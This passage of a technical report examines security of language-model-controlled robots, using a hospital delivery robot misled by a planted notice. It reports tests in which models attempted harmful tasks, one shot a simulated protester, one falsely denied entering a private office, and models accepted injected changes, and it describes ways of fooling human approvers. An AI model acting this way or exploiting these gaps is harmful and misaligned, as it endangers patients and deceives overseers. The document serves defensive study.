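Robocurve, an American company that evaluates robots, published a test of this problem in November 2026. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google controlled a pair of robot arms and received orders for five hazardous tasks, such as pouring water into a toaster. The images from the cameras were either unaltered, blurred or edited so that dangerous objects looked harmless. Each model faced each combination 12 times, which gives 900 trials. ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports the counts:

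| Images | Trials in which the model attempted the task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Edited | 291 of 300 | 97% |

The result for edited images is the least surprising. A model that sees an apple where there is a doll has no reason to refuse to cut it, and a validator that relied on the same images would make the same mistake. The result for blurred images is more worrying, because a dirty lens can blur an image without any attacker. With unaltered images, the models attempted more than a quarter of the tasks although they could see what was in front of them. Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) reports that they were using their highest available reasoning settings. A limit on an arm's force does not depend on recognising the object, so it would have applied equally under all three conditions.

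Refusal rates also vary widely between tests. In a Robocurve test from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra together attempted 177 of 200 dangerous tasks with real arms and ordinary images, according to the counts in Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Fable refused all 20 orders to stab a doll and none of the other 80 orders, while Astra refused 2 of 100 on safety grounds. The September and November tests used different tasks and a different selection of models, so the lower figure in November does not show that models had become safer. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* notes that the September test used only one wording for each task. Small changes in wording can change what a robot does, so another phrasing might have produced quite different numbers.

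Fable's 20 refusals show that a model can refuse a command that no rule covers. A validator that checked only speed limits would have let the arm stab the doll at any permitted speed. Such refusals are useful, but a designer should not rely on them.

Good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of good behaviour in a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and in control of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in the hypotheticals, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected it had. The situations were designed to provoke failures, so these are not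 rates to expect in daily use. For a hospital whose delivery orders exclude private offices, the false denials are still a good reason to check the robot's position with software that does not rely on the model's account.

Models can also fail to recognise a harm that involves no obvious violence. Lindahl (2025) describes tests at Carnegie Mellon University in which models overwhelmingly approved an order to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who depend on such aids compared losing them to having a leg broken. A robot could take the aid slowly and gently, so limits on speed and force would not prevent this harm. A validator would need a rule that explicitly forbids the robot from taking mobility aids from anyone.

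A hospital that relies on refusals would also have to retest them whenever it changes the model. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models had to deliver a package in a simulation, using a robot that also carried a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who blocked the way, whereas Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. An engineer using ROSClaw can swap models in under two minutes by editing one setting. The speed limits and the list of permitted functions stay the same, but the robot may then accept orders that it refused before the swap.

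## Can a command be safe and still unauthorised?

A robot can obey every safety rule and still do something nobody ordered. In Chepuri and Srivastava's hospital example, the printed notice diverts the delivery from Station 101 to Station 103. The new route involves no collision, speeding or dangerous handling, so a speed limit or an obstacle sensor would not stop the robot from taking the medicine to the wrong station.

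AuthGuard-R runs two checks on each proposed action, and the results can differ:

| Proposed action | Safety check | Authorisation check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to Station 101, as ordered | Pass | Pass | The robot drives |
| Drive to Station 103 because of the notice | Pass | Fail | The robot does not go, and the software can ask the operator |
| Drive to Station 103 after the operator signs a change | Pass | Pass | The robot drives |
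| Drive to Station 101 while a patient blocks the doorway | Fail | Pass | The robot waits |

If the notice is true and Station 101 has closed, the operator confirms the new destination and signs a new version of the order. The software marks the old version as superseded and logs how the two are related. The drive to Station 103 is physically the same either way, and only the operator's signature makes it acceptable. Chepuri and Srivastava plan to test this with pairs of cases that differ only in whether the operator authenticated the change. A system that refused all changes would stop the attack, but it would also prevent staff from redirecting their own robot.

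*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed test for robots that act under a language model's direction, distinguishes what a robot "can do" from what it "may do". It counts opening a restricted door without permission as a governance failure, even if the door opens smoothly and the task succeeds.

### The two checks in formal terms

Let *s* be the state of the robot and its surroundings, *a* a proposed action, *t* the time and *M* the mission, which is the structured order that the operator signed. The two checks are then:

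S(s, a) = 1: action *a* is safe in state *s*

a ∈ Π<sub>M</sub>(s, t): action *a* belongs to the set of actions that mission *M* permits in state *s* at time *t*

The controller carries out the action only if both conditions hold.

The safety function S does not take *M* as an input. It returns the same result for a drive to Station 103 whether the operator ordered that drive, a different one or nothing. Better sensors and stricter speed limits would not change this, because the robot's physical surroundings do not reveal what the operator ordered.

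If an engineer added a safety rule that forbids Station 103 during this delivery, it would in effect be an authorisation rule, and someone would still have to make sure that it came from the operator. As designed, RoboGuard, the temporal-logic system, could not write such a rule, because the model that writes its constraints has no information about which station the user asked for.

Calling a safety check "authorization" can hide the difference between a safe command and an authorised one. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that uses fixed rules to decide whether to "authorize" a command, based on safety-relevant properties drawn from ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal-care robots. That decision is separate from whether the person who gave the command was entitled to give it.

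Authorisation cannot replace safety either. The operator signs before the robot leaves and cannot know who will be standing in the corridor ten minutes later. A person may also knowingly order something harmful. *MobileGrail* (2026), which deals with agents that operate phones, therefore lets its safety policy override the user's permission.

The safety and authorisation checks must both run before every action, using the robot's state at that point. Chepuri and Srivastava prove by induction on the number of actions that if each action passes both checks, the whole plan is safe and authorised. They call a plan "safety-compliant mission hijacking" if the robot can execute it, it passes the safety check, and at least one of its actions is unauthorised.

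### What the operator signs

An ordinary sentence is a poor basis for the authorisation check, because it leaves too many limits unstated. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of an order to run a laboratory experiment, which doesn't define the quantities of chemicals or say which anomaly calls for an evacuation. Software called the mission compiler therefore turns the operator's sentence into thirteen fields. For the delivery, they could look like this (the speed limit and the guard are illustrative):

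| Field | Value in the delivery | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Mission identifier | A unique number | Mixing up two orders |
| Robot identity | This delivery robot | Use of the order by another, perhaps stronger, robot |
| Issuer | The operator | Orders from people with no right to give them |
| Task | The order in ordinary words | Nothing; it explains the mission to people |
| Actions | Drive, pick up, carry, hand over | Recording video |
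| Objects | Package P1 | Carrying a different package |
| Regions | Pharmacy Desk A, public corridor, Station 101 | Entering a private office or delivering to Station 103 |
| Limits | At most 0.8 metres per second | Driving faster, even below the robot's general limit |
| Guards | Hand over only at Station 101 | Taking a permitted step at the wrong moment |
| Expiry | 14:30 | Acting on the order after the deadline |
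| Nonce | A number used only once | Repeating a completed delivery |
| Risk policy | One operator's approval is enough | Skipping the extra approvals that riskier actions need |
| Version | 1, then 2 after a change | Acting on an order that a newer one has replaced |

A language model may help to fill in the fields, but the result has no authority until fixed rules have checked its format and the operator has confirmed it. The operator's software then computes the signature σ:

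σ = Sign(H(tag ‖ Encode(M)))

Encode writes the mission in one standard form, so the same mission always produces the same data. H turns the data into a short hash, and Sign uses the operator's private key. The tag is a fixed label that stops anyone from passing off a signature on another kind of document as a signature on a mission.

The authorisation check compares the proposed action with every field except the task field, whose sentence it never interprets. Every comparison has to succeed. If one fails, the software shows the operator a reason, for example that the object is out of scope or the mission has expired.

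### What a notice may change

In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, each field has its own list of permitted sources. A single trust score for the whole prompt would not work, because one prompt can contain the signed order, text from a camera image and the model's own explanation. Trusted state-estimation software may update the robot's position or report an obstacle. Text in camera images, speech, retrieved documents and the model's own output may inform a plan but cannot expand what the plan is authorised to do.

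Under this rule, the notice may prompt the robot to ask whether Station 101 is closed. It may also influence any choice the mission leaves open, such as which of two permitted corridors to take. An attacker can therefore still slow or stop the delivery without breaking the rule.

Research on software agents has reached much the same principle. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives an agent's permissions only from the authenticated request, so text written by the model cannot create or widen a permission. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks the origin of sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment. It accepts a value that appears in an untrusted document if the trusted part of the task also supports it. This makes sense for a robot too, because a notice that happens to name Station 101 is no reason to cancel the delivery there.

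Labels are easy to attach when data enters the system, but a language model mixes its inputs, which makes the labels hard to preserve. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that a guarantee based on tracking data "holds only where the tracking reaches". In Chepuri and Srivastava's trials, the test software assigned the labels, so the trials do not show how reliably a working robot could assign them.

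This weakness matters little for the changed destination, because Station 103 is not in the signed mission and the check rejects it whatever its label. The labels become essential when a permission depends on a condition. Suppose the operator signs a mission that permits Station 103 only if Station 101 is closed. The software must then accept a report of the closure from a door sensor and reject one from a piece of paper, and it can tell them apart only by their labels.

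### Two planners and 240 trials

Chepuri and Srivastava ran half of their 240 trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and half on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. They counted a trial only if the model produced an action that broke the signed mission. The table combines all the trials, with 20 per model for each type of change.

| What the injected text tried to change | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
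| The goal, such as the destination | 1 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| The object | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| The permitted area | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| A numeric limit | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The status of untrusted text, presented as a genuine update | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The permitted tools and sensors | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | 23 of 120 | 86 of 120 |

AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 unauthorised actions. The models' own resistance varied too much to serve as protection. Claude almost never changed the goal but usually accepted a different object, which in a hospital could mean the wrong medicine. Both models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their rates are weak evidence of how a current planner would behave.

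The rate at which the models complied may overstate the physical danger. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that many attacks that succeed as text fail on a real robot because the robot cannot reach the target, lacks the skill or runs into a collision limit. The overstatement is probably small when an attack changes the destination, since a robot that can drive to Station 101 can usually drive to Station 103.

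The software rejected 109 out of 109 actions, but the count included only actions that broke the signed mission. The software is designed to reject those, so any lower result would have meant a bug. The trials are therefore a useful test of the program, about 1,800 lines of Python, but they don't measure how often a hospital would write the mission correctly.

In the other test, which did not use a language model, Chepuri and Srivastava wrote eleven unauthorised actions by hand, although their breakdown by category adds up to only ten. The actions included reusing a completed order, presenting one robot's order to another robot and avoiding a required approval. All were physically acceptable by design. The safety check alone let every one through, while the two checks together stopped them all.

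The two checks also accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test, but seven is a very small sample. Software that wrongly refused a third of legitimate actions would still accept all seven about one time in seventeen. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary.

### When the mission is wrong

Chepuri and Srivastava's proofs hold only if the authorisation check, the clock, the register of missions and the estimate of the robot's position are all correct. If the positioning software reports Station 101 while the robot stands at Station 103, the check will approve the handover there. If a technician restores the register from an old backup, a completed delivery may become active again, and the robot could repeat it with a valid signature.

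The mission can also be at fault, as happened once during the trials. It should have allowed the robot to return to its base only when a trusted reading showed a low battery, but it lacked that condition, so the software accepted the model's proposal to return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition and replayed the action, the software rejected it. They found the gap because they were looking for failures, but a hospital might find it only when a robot turned round in the middle of a delivery.

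Translating the operator's sentence into fields is another likely source of error. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that if this step goes wrong, the planning software will plan correctly for the wrong task. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors occur when software turns instructions into temporal logic. They divided the translation into parts, including one that works out the logical structure of a sentence, such as "do this until that happens", and one that matches its words to real objects and places.

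The best system translated the structure of sentences almost perfectly once placeholders replaced the phrases for objects and places. Matching those phrases to the right objects and places was much less accurate. In a warehouse scenario, where "long chair" had to be recognised as a bench, the best method matched only 34.4 per cent of the phrases correctly. With both steps together, the best combination produced a correct formula for 46 to 60 per cent of the sentences, depending on the scenario.

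A current system would probably do better, because the language models in that study were small and are now outdated, and a mission form is simpler than a temporal-logic formula. But a mission still depends on the weak step, which is turning "the office" into a particular room. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) matched or exceeded the accuracy of the best models that can run locally, with up to ten times less computing time and energy. This makes it more practical to translate orders on the robot itself, but the operator still has to check that the form names the right room.

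### Missions that permit too much

A mission can be free of errors and still be so broad that an attacker can exploit it. Suppose a busy nurse signs one mission in the morning that covers every package and every station until the evening. The notice can then send P1 to Station 103, and the authorisation check will pass. The signature is valid and the destination is on the list, so the robot is again a confused deputy.

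Narrow missions have the opposite fault. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that an estimate of the authority a task needs can be too narrow or too broad, and that an injected instruction can use any spare authority. Experiments with software agents illustrate both errors.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested permissions that last for seconds and cover a few calls. With these permissions, the success rate of a standard set of attacks on office and banking agents fell from 45.6 to 5.1 per cent with GPT-4o and from 33.2 per cent to zero with GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still worked targeted only the text of an answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others worked because the policy did not protect a particular value or mark a field as untrusted. These are the same kind of gap as the missing battery condition.

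Switching on the permissions also reduced the share of normal tasks that the agents completed, by between 3.1 and 11.7 percentage points depending on the model and the test. The drop was larger with Progent, an older system. Its policies often allowed only the values that a model had anticipated from the task, so legitimate calls with other values failed. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

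Li and colleagues report a loss of at most three points with PACE. That figure is for a version that can restore some calls that one of its checks has blocked, whereas their strictest guarantee applies only to a version that cannot. None of these experiments involved a robot, and wrongly refusing a step may leave a robot standing in a corridor.

### The price of a new signature

Circumstances in a hospital change all day, and under AuthGuard-R every change of destination needs a new signature. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's software took less than 0.1 milliseconds to check a permission, so the delay comes from waiting for a person to respond. If a robot makes 200 deliveries a day, 5 per cent of them need a change, and the operator takes five minutes to respond each time, the robot waits for 50 minutes a day and staff have to interrupt their work ten times.

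The operator can avoid some of these interruptions by approving alternatives in the mission in advance, such as either of two corridors or one of several substitute containers. This is harmless if every alternative is acceptable whoever or whatever selects it. Two corridors usually meet that test, but two nurse stations do not, because P1 is meant for a patient at only one of them. If the mission listed both stations as permitted, a false notice could send P1 to the wrong one. For a destination, it is better to attach a condition that a trusted sensor can confirm.

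Chepuri and Srivastava also propose a small set of emergency actions that need no new signature. The robot may stop, remove a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or call for help. None of these actions completes the medicine delivery, which still needs a decision.

*MobileGrail* is more flexible about details that an order leaves out. A phone agent told to add an event to the calendar may take the address from a booking confirmation, because the user has already asked for the entry and only the address is missing. If the same confirmation contains an instruction to forward the user's itinerary to a stranger, the agent may not follow it. This rule makes an agent much more convenient, but it would be risky for the delivery robot. If the operator orders P1 taken to "whichever station is open", the notice supplies the missing detail, so whoever taped it to the wall chooses the destination.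 The hospital could instead let the robot read the destination from an authenticated patient record, which a visitor cannot alter by putting up a notice.

All of these remedies require someone to think about exceptions beforehand, and people tend to put that off. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 35 people without a software background to set standing rules for a digital assistant in four areas, including spending money and deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Nurses who write missions for a robot may well do the same and put off deciding on exceptions until the delivery is under way. A hospital could have specialists prepare missions for its common routes, but a template written to suit every ward is likely to permit more than any single delivery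 needs.

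## When does human approval protect people?

If nobody has decided in advance whether to allow a command, the approval gate holds it until an authorized person releases it. The gate is simple software. Whether it protects anyone depends mostly on how much information the request gives the approver and how many other requests she has to answer that day.

### How RCAN holds a command

In RCAN, the hospital lists the types of action that need approval in the robot's configuration file. A command of a listed type then goes through four steps:

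1. The robot's software holds the command and sends out a message called PENDING_AUTH. It contains the command's identifier, the type of action, a description in ordinary language and the time left to answer.
2. A person with the role OWNER or CREATOR replies with an AUTHORIZE message, which contains the identifier and the decision to approve or deny. RCAN's *Physical AI Safety* requires her to sign it.
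3. If she approves, the software passes the command on and logs it together with the approval.
4. If she denies it, the software drops the command, returns an error to the sender and logs the refusal.

According to the RCAN Working Group's *AI Decision Accountability at the Protocol Layer* (2026), an approval covers one command and then expires. The agent can't write the approval message itself unless someone has given it an owner's login and key.

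The approval gate is optional, and any type of action that the hospital forgot to list runs without approval. The hospital can also choose what happens when nobody answers a request. If it chooses "allow", the robot acts once the time runs out, and the log records that nobody approved the action. Another rule on the same page requires the software to drop the command in that case, so the two conflict as written. RCAN's sample configuration blocks the command after 30 seconds without an answer. Blocking is the only sensible setting for movement near people, because a nurse who doesn't answer while washing her hands hasn't approved the movement.

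For some approvals, RCAN can also require proof that a person is close to the robot. It describes three ways to get this proof: the person scans a one-time code that the robot displays, the robot checks the strength of a Bluetooth signal (typically within 5 metres), or the robot uses ultra-wideband radio to measure the distance, accurate to about 30 centimetres. The robot then issues a token that is valid for 300 seconds. The detailed rules mainly cover clearing an emergency stop. Each token works only once for this purpose, and the hospital has to switch the requirement on. Triggering the stop never requires a token.

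This check prevents someone at home from restarting a robot that has stopped beside a patient, but it doesn't show that the person nearby looked at anything. A Bluetooth signal can pass through a wall, and the person can walk to another ward in 300 seconds. Anyone who approves a movement near people should be able to see the robot's path when they approve it.

### Several approvers for riskier actions

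In AuthGuard-R, the number of approvals depends on the action. Chepuri and Srivastava give each action *a* in state *s* a risk score ρ, based on such things as the type of action, the region, the force and the effect on privacy. Two thresholds, τ<sub>1</sub> and τ<sub>2</sub>, then determine how many people have to agree:

| Risk score | Approvals needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(a, s) < τ<sub>1</sub> | 1 | Driving in a public corridor |
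| τ<sub>1</sub> ≤ ρ(a, s) < τ<sub>2</sub> | 2 | Entering a restricted area, with an operator and a supervisor |
| ρ(a, s) ≥ τ<sub>2</sub> | *t* out of *n* entitled people | Disabling a safety interlock or handling hazardous material |

Fixed software assigns the type of action, so the model can't lower the score by describing the action differently. For the highest class, the approvers sign the mission's identifier, the action, a summary of the robot's state, an expiry time and a counter. A supervisor's approval for the robot to enter one restricted room therefore doesn't cover the others. RCAN's approval message has fields only for the command's identifier and the decision, so a supervisor's signature on it doesn't record what she believed she was approving.

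Schrock (2026) proposes a similar format for software in general in *EP Multi-Party Quorum*, a draft that is not yet a standard. He takes the idea from the two-person rule used for nuclear release and large money transfers, under which no single person, however senior, can cause the action.

A second approver helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4 per cent. But if half of the requests each person misses hide the harm well enough to fool any reader, both miss about 11 per cent. Chepuri and Srivastava's proof covers an attacker who has stolen fewer keys than the rule requires, but not one who deceives the people holding the keys. The second approval adds much only if the second person has another source of information, such as a view of the corridor or a call to the nurse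 station.

### What the approver has to see

Suppose the printed notice has led the agent to propose Station 103, and the hospital's rules refer the change to a supervisor. A useful request would contain at least these lines (the details are illustrative):

| Line in the request | Content in this case | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Deliver package P1 | The wrong object or action |
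| Robot | Delivery robot 2, now beside the lifts | A command meant for another machine |
| Place | Station 103; the signed order names Station 101 | A changed destination |
| Limits | At most 0.8 metres per second, until 14:30 | A movement that is faster or later than ordered |
| Source of the change | Text in a camera image | A change made by someone with no authority |

Without the last line, the supervisor can see that the destination has changed but has to guess whether a colleague changed it. AuthGuard-R's software has the information for that line because it labels every field with its source. RCAN requires much less. Its rules have no separate field for the place, the limits or the source, so all of these would have to fit into the description. In one sample gate, for driving near people, the reason is "Shared-space navigation above 0.5m/s". A supervisor who read only that would not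 know where the robot was going. They would not know its speed either, because the sample's listed condition doesn't include one.

A supervisor can see the exact command and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on agents that work with computer files, points out that approval prompts show commands instead of their effects. Approving a routine-looking request to run a short installation script permits whatever code the script contains. The same problem would arise with a robot if the prompt showed only a pair of map coordinates or the name of a stored routine, such as "tidy_ward". For coordinates, the supervisor needs to see the room's name and the route on a map. For a stored routine, she needs to see the movements it contains.

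An agent's explanation of its request, such as "Station 101 is closed, so I'll take the package to 103 instead", is weak evidence that the command is justified, because the same model produced both from the same false notice. The explanation can match the agent's plan and still mislead the supervisor. An attacker can also target the explanation directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that work at Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that present reviewers with benign-looking summaries. Conventional software should therefore build the approval request from the command that the robot will execute. The agent's explanation can appear below it, labelled as the agent's.

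### How approval fails

RCAN's sample configuration would hold for human approval every action that handles an object and every drive in an area shared with people. A single delivery would need at least three approvals, one each for picking up the package, driving and handing it over. At 200 deliveries a day, there would be at least 600 requests. If each took 30 seconds to read properly, someone would spend at least five hours a day reading them.

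*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to the Singapore Consensus, Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, have each named it a core vulnerability. The best data are on coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* sorted 290 reports about such agents by cause and found that faults in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports had both faults). Some of these users faced hundreds of prompts per session.

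These counts show how approval fails, but not how often, because the reports don't count the harmful actions that users caught. People may also be more careless with files on a computer than with a machine that can hit someone. Still, the users who switched on automatic approval did so knowingly, to avoid the prompts, and staff on a ward with 600 requests a day would be tempted to do the same.

Fatigue also means that asking for approval more often can make a robot less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that refers five hundred actions a day to its reviewer has more oversight than one that refers five, but a worse outcome. An attacker can exploit this by triggering many harmless requests before the harmful one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the problem grows with the number of agents and can go unnoticed for a long time before anything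 goes wrong. An approval log doesn't show whether anyone read the requests.

Even a rested approver can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes this worse, since people are more likely to agree with a decision they see before forming their own. The nurse in the delivery example is also waiting for the medicine, and the quickest way to get it is to press "approve". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* identifies the general problem that a user has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. For the riskier actions, the hospital should ask someone who isn't waiting for the package to review the request.

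An approver in another room relies on the robot's report, which an attacker may have falsified. She may also approve a whole plan after understanding only one step. If a twelve-step plan begins with fetching P1 and ends with handing it to a nurse, a busy supervisor could easily overlook that step seven switches on the video camera. A separate approval request for the camera would make that step hard to miss. Such requests should be rare, because frequent requests cause approval fatigue.

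Repeated attempts can get past a human approver, as they can get past a validator. If the approver catches 80 per cent of harmful requests and judges each one independently, an agent that makes five harmful requests has about a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one through. RCAN claims that the agent "cannot re-issue the command", but its gate rules contain no test for a slightly altered version of the same request. A simple remedy is to show the approver which requests she or a colleague refused earlier in the same delivery.

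The threat model for OpenClaw, a software agent that can run commands on a computer, openly describes these problems. Its section *Execution (AML.TA0005)* covers attacks in which injected text changes the values in a tool call, as when a notice replaces Station 101 with Station 103. The existing protection is human approval for dangerous commands, and the remaining risk is listed as "High - relies on user judgment". The recommended improvement is to have software check the values. The threat model also lists a high risk that an attacker disguises a command so that it never triggers an approval request. The same thing could happen in a robot if approval were required for "enter restricted area" but not for a general command to drive to a pair of coordinates.

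### One harmful approval every 12.5 days

An invented example shows how these failures add up. Suppose a hospital's robots send 200 approval requests a day, one request in 500 is harmful, and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones. If *N* is the number of requests per day, *h* the harmful share and *c* the share of harmful requests that the reviewer catches, the average time between harmful approvals is

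T = 1 / (N × h × (1 − c)) = 1 / (200 × 0.002 × 0.2) = 12.5 days

The reviewer would therefore approve about 29 harmful requests a year, even though nearly all her decisions are correct. She would see a harmful request only every two or three days, with hundreds of harmless ones in between, so the 80 per cent figure may well be optimistic.

Now suppose that a validator and an authorisation check come first. They block three quarters of the harmful requests, approve 180 requests a day at most that plainly match a signed order, and leave about 20 for the reviewer. At 30 seconds each, her work falls from 100 minutes a day to 10, so she may also catch more. The outcome depends heavily on whether the software ever lets a harmful request through by itself:

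| Arrangement | Requests the reviewer reads per day | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer reads everything and catches 80% | 200 | One every 12.5 days |
| Software first; the reviewer still catches 80% | About 20 | One every 50 days |
| Software first; the reviewer now catches 95% | About 20 | One every 200 days |
| As above, but the software wrongly approves a tenth of the harmful requests | About 20 | One every 23 days |

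Removing requests helps in every row, but most of the gain is lost in the last row because no person sees the requests that the software approves. A hospital should therefore be stricter about what its software may approve alone than about what the software refers to a person. Signed orders with narrow limits make this easier.

The share of harmful requests that reviewers catch matters most here, and neither robot design includes a measurement of it. Chepuri and Srivastava tested whether an action could get past the approval rule without the required signatures, but no people read requests in their tests. RCAN's planned benchmarks measure how long an approval takes. A hospital could measure the catch rate by planting harmful requests that the robot can't execute. If reviewers caught 40 out of 50, the true rate would probably lie between 67 and 89 per cent. Reviewers who know that some requests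 are planted may also read more carefully.

### When the command is itself the decision

A nurse who commands a robot directly by tapping Station 101 chooses the package's destination before the robot proposes one, so a proposal can't anchor her. She can still tap the wrong station, but she knows which one she meant. An approver has to infer someone else's intention from a request, and may not know the original order if she didn't give it.

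Designers can make approval more like a direct command by asking the person for information instead of a yes. Before the software shows the agent's proposed destination, the nurse could select the destination herself, and the robot would move only if the two matched. If the agent had wrongly taken Station 103 from a notice, the mismatch would be obvious. The Singapore Consensus describes a related option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, called return of control, which lets a person change the parameters or add context before the action goes ahead. Entering information takes longer than pressing a button, so this approach suits only a few important fields.

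A single approval at the start may be the wrong safeguard for continuous movement. According to the same report, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires a person to supervise actively in a watch mode for some tasks, and declines others. A robot that moves an arm next to a patient probably belongs in watch mode, with someone in the room and a stop button within reach. The hospital would then have to supervise the robot much as it would a directly operated machine, and would lose most of the labour savings it hoped for.

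### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended law, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, and the measures must match its risks, its autonomy and its context. RCAN claims that its approval gate "satisfies" this article. Set against the article's list of what the overseer must be able to do, the claim looks too strong:

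| The overseer must be able to | What RCAN's gate contributes |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor its operation | A description of each held command |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Nothing |
| Interpret the system's output correctly | The description, if it is a good one |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A refusal, but only before the listed types of action |
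| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | Nothing in the gate; RCAN has a separate emergency stop |

A robot can also follow RCAN with no gates at all, or with one that treats silence as consent. The Working Group's brief is inconsistent about how RCAN relates to compliance. It presents RCAN "not as a compliance recipe" but as infrastructure that helps to demonstrate compliance, and later states that the gate "directly implements" Article 14. The first claim is defensible, because a log of who approved what, and when, would be useful evidence for an assessor. The assessor would still have to judge whether the oversight worked, and there is no settled standard for that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers have recognised their own automation bias.

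The article doesn't apply to high-risk systems yet. The Working Group's brief, written in March 2026, gives August 2026 as the start date, but the EU has since postponed it. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as part of a regulated product.

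EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the amendment exempts robots that count as machinery from the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The machinery rules take effect on 20 January 2027, and the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to them by 2 August 2028. It is not yet clear how closely these will follow Article 14.

A delivery agent may not count as high-risk. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation or convenience. Software that detects people in a corridor would therefore have a safety function, but an agent that only plans deliveries might not. SRD Rechtsanwälte caution that a system can still count as a safety component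 if its failure would endanger people. A robot maker could hardly rule out that danger for an agent that chooses where a heavy machine drives.

Even where Article 14 applies, most of its duties fall on the provider, who builds the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In a hospital, much of the context is staffing. The company that supplies the approval gate can make each request clear, but the hospital decides how many requests each supervisor has to answer.

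## Can an agent be locked out, and can the lockout be abused?

A nurse who sees the delivery robot heading for a patient has to be able to stop it even if the model is slow, mistaken or influenced by an attacker. She cannot wait for a supervisor to refuse a command, because the robot is already moving. A technician who opens the robot for repair needs a stronger guarantee, and an administrator who suspects the agent needs a different one.

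| Lockout | What it prevents | What it leaves possible | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Hazardous motion, whoever ordered it | Shocks from live parts; new commands after the reset | A person who resets the stop and then restarts the robot |
| Energy isolation | Start-up and the release of stored energy | Injury from an energy source the technician overlooked | The technician who holds the key |
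| Suspension of access | New commands from one sender | Movements already under way; commands from everyone else | An administrator |

### Emergency stop and reset

Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, the stop must latch and override every other function. Resetting it must not restart the machine, only allow a restart. Manuals+'s *Pneumatic Safety Valves Safety Function* describes such a circuit. After someone resets the emergency stop button, the machine stays still until they also press and release a separate reset button. The second step gives them a chance to check that nobody is within reach.

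IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 brakes the machine under power and cuts the power when it has stopped.
- Category 2 brakes the machine under power and leaves the power on.

Only the first two qualify as emergency stops, and the right choice between them depends on the robot. A slow wheeled robot with good brakes can usually lose power safely. A humanoid that loses power mid-step falls over, possibly onto a patient, so it needs a category 1 stop and a way to settle into a stable posture before it loses power.

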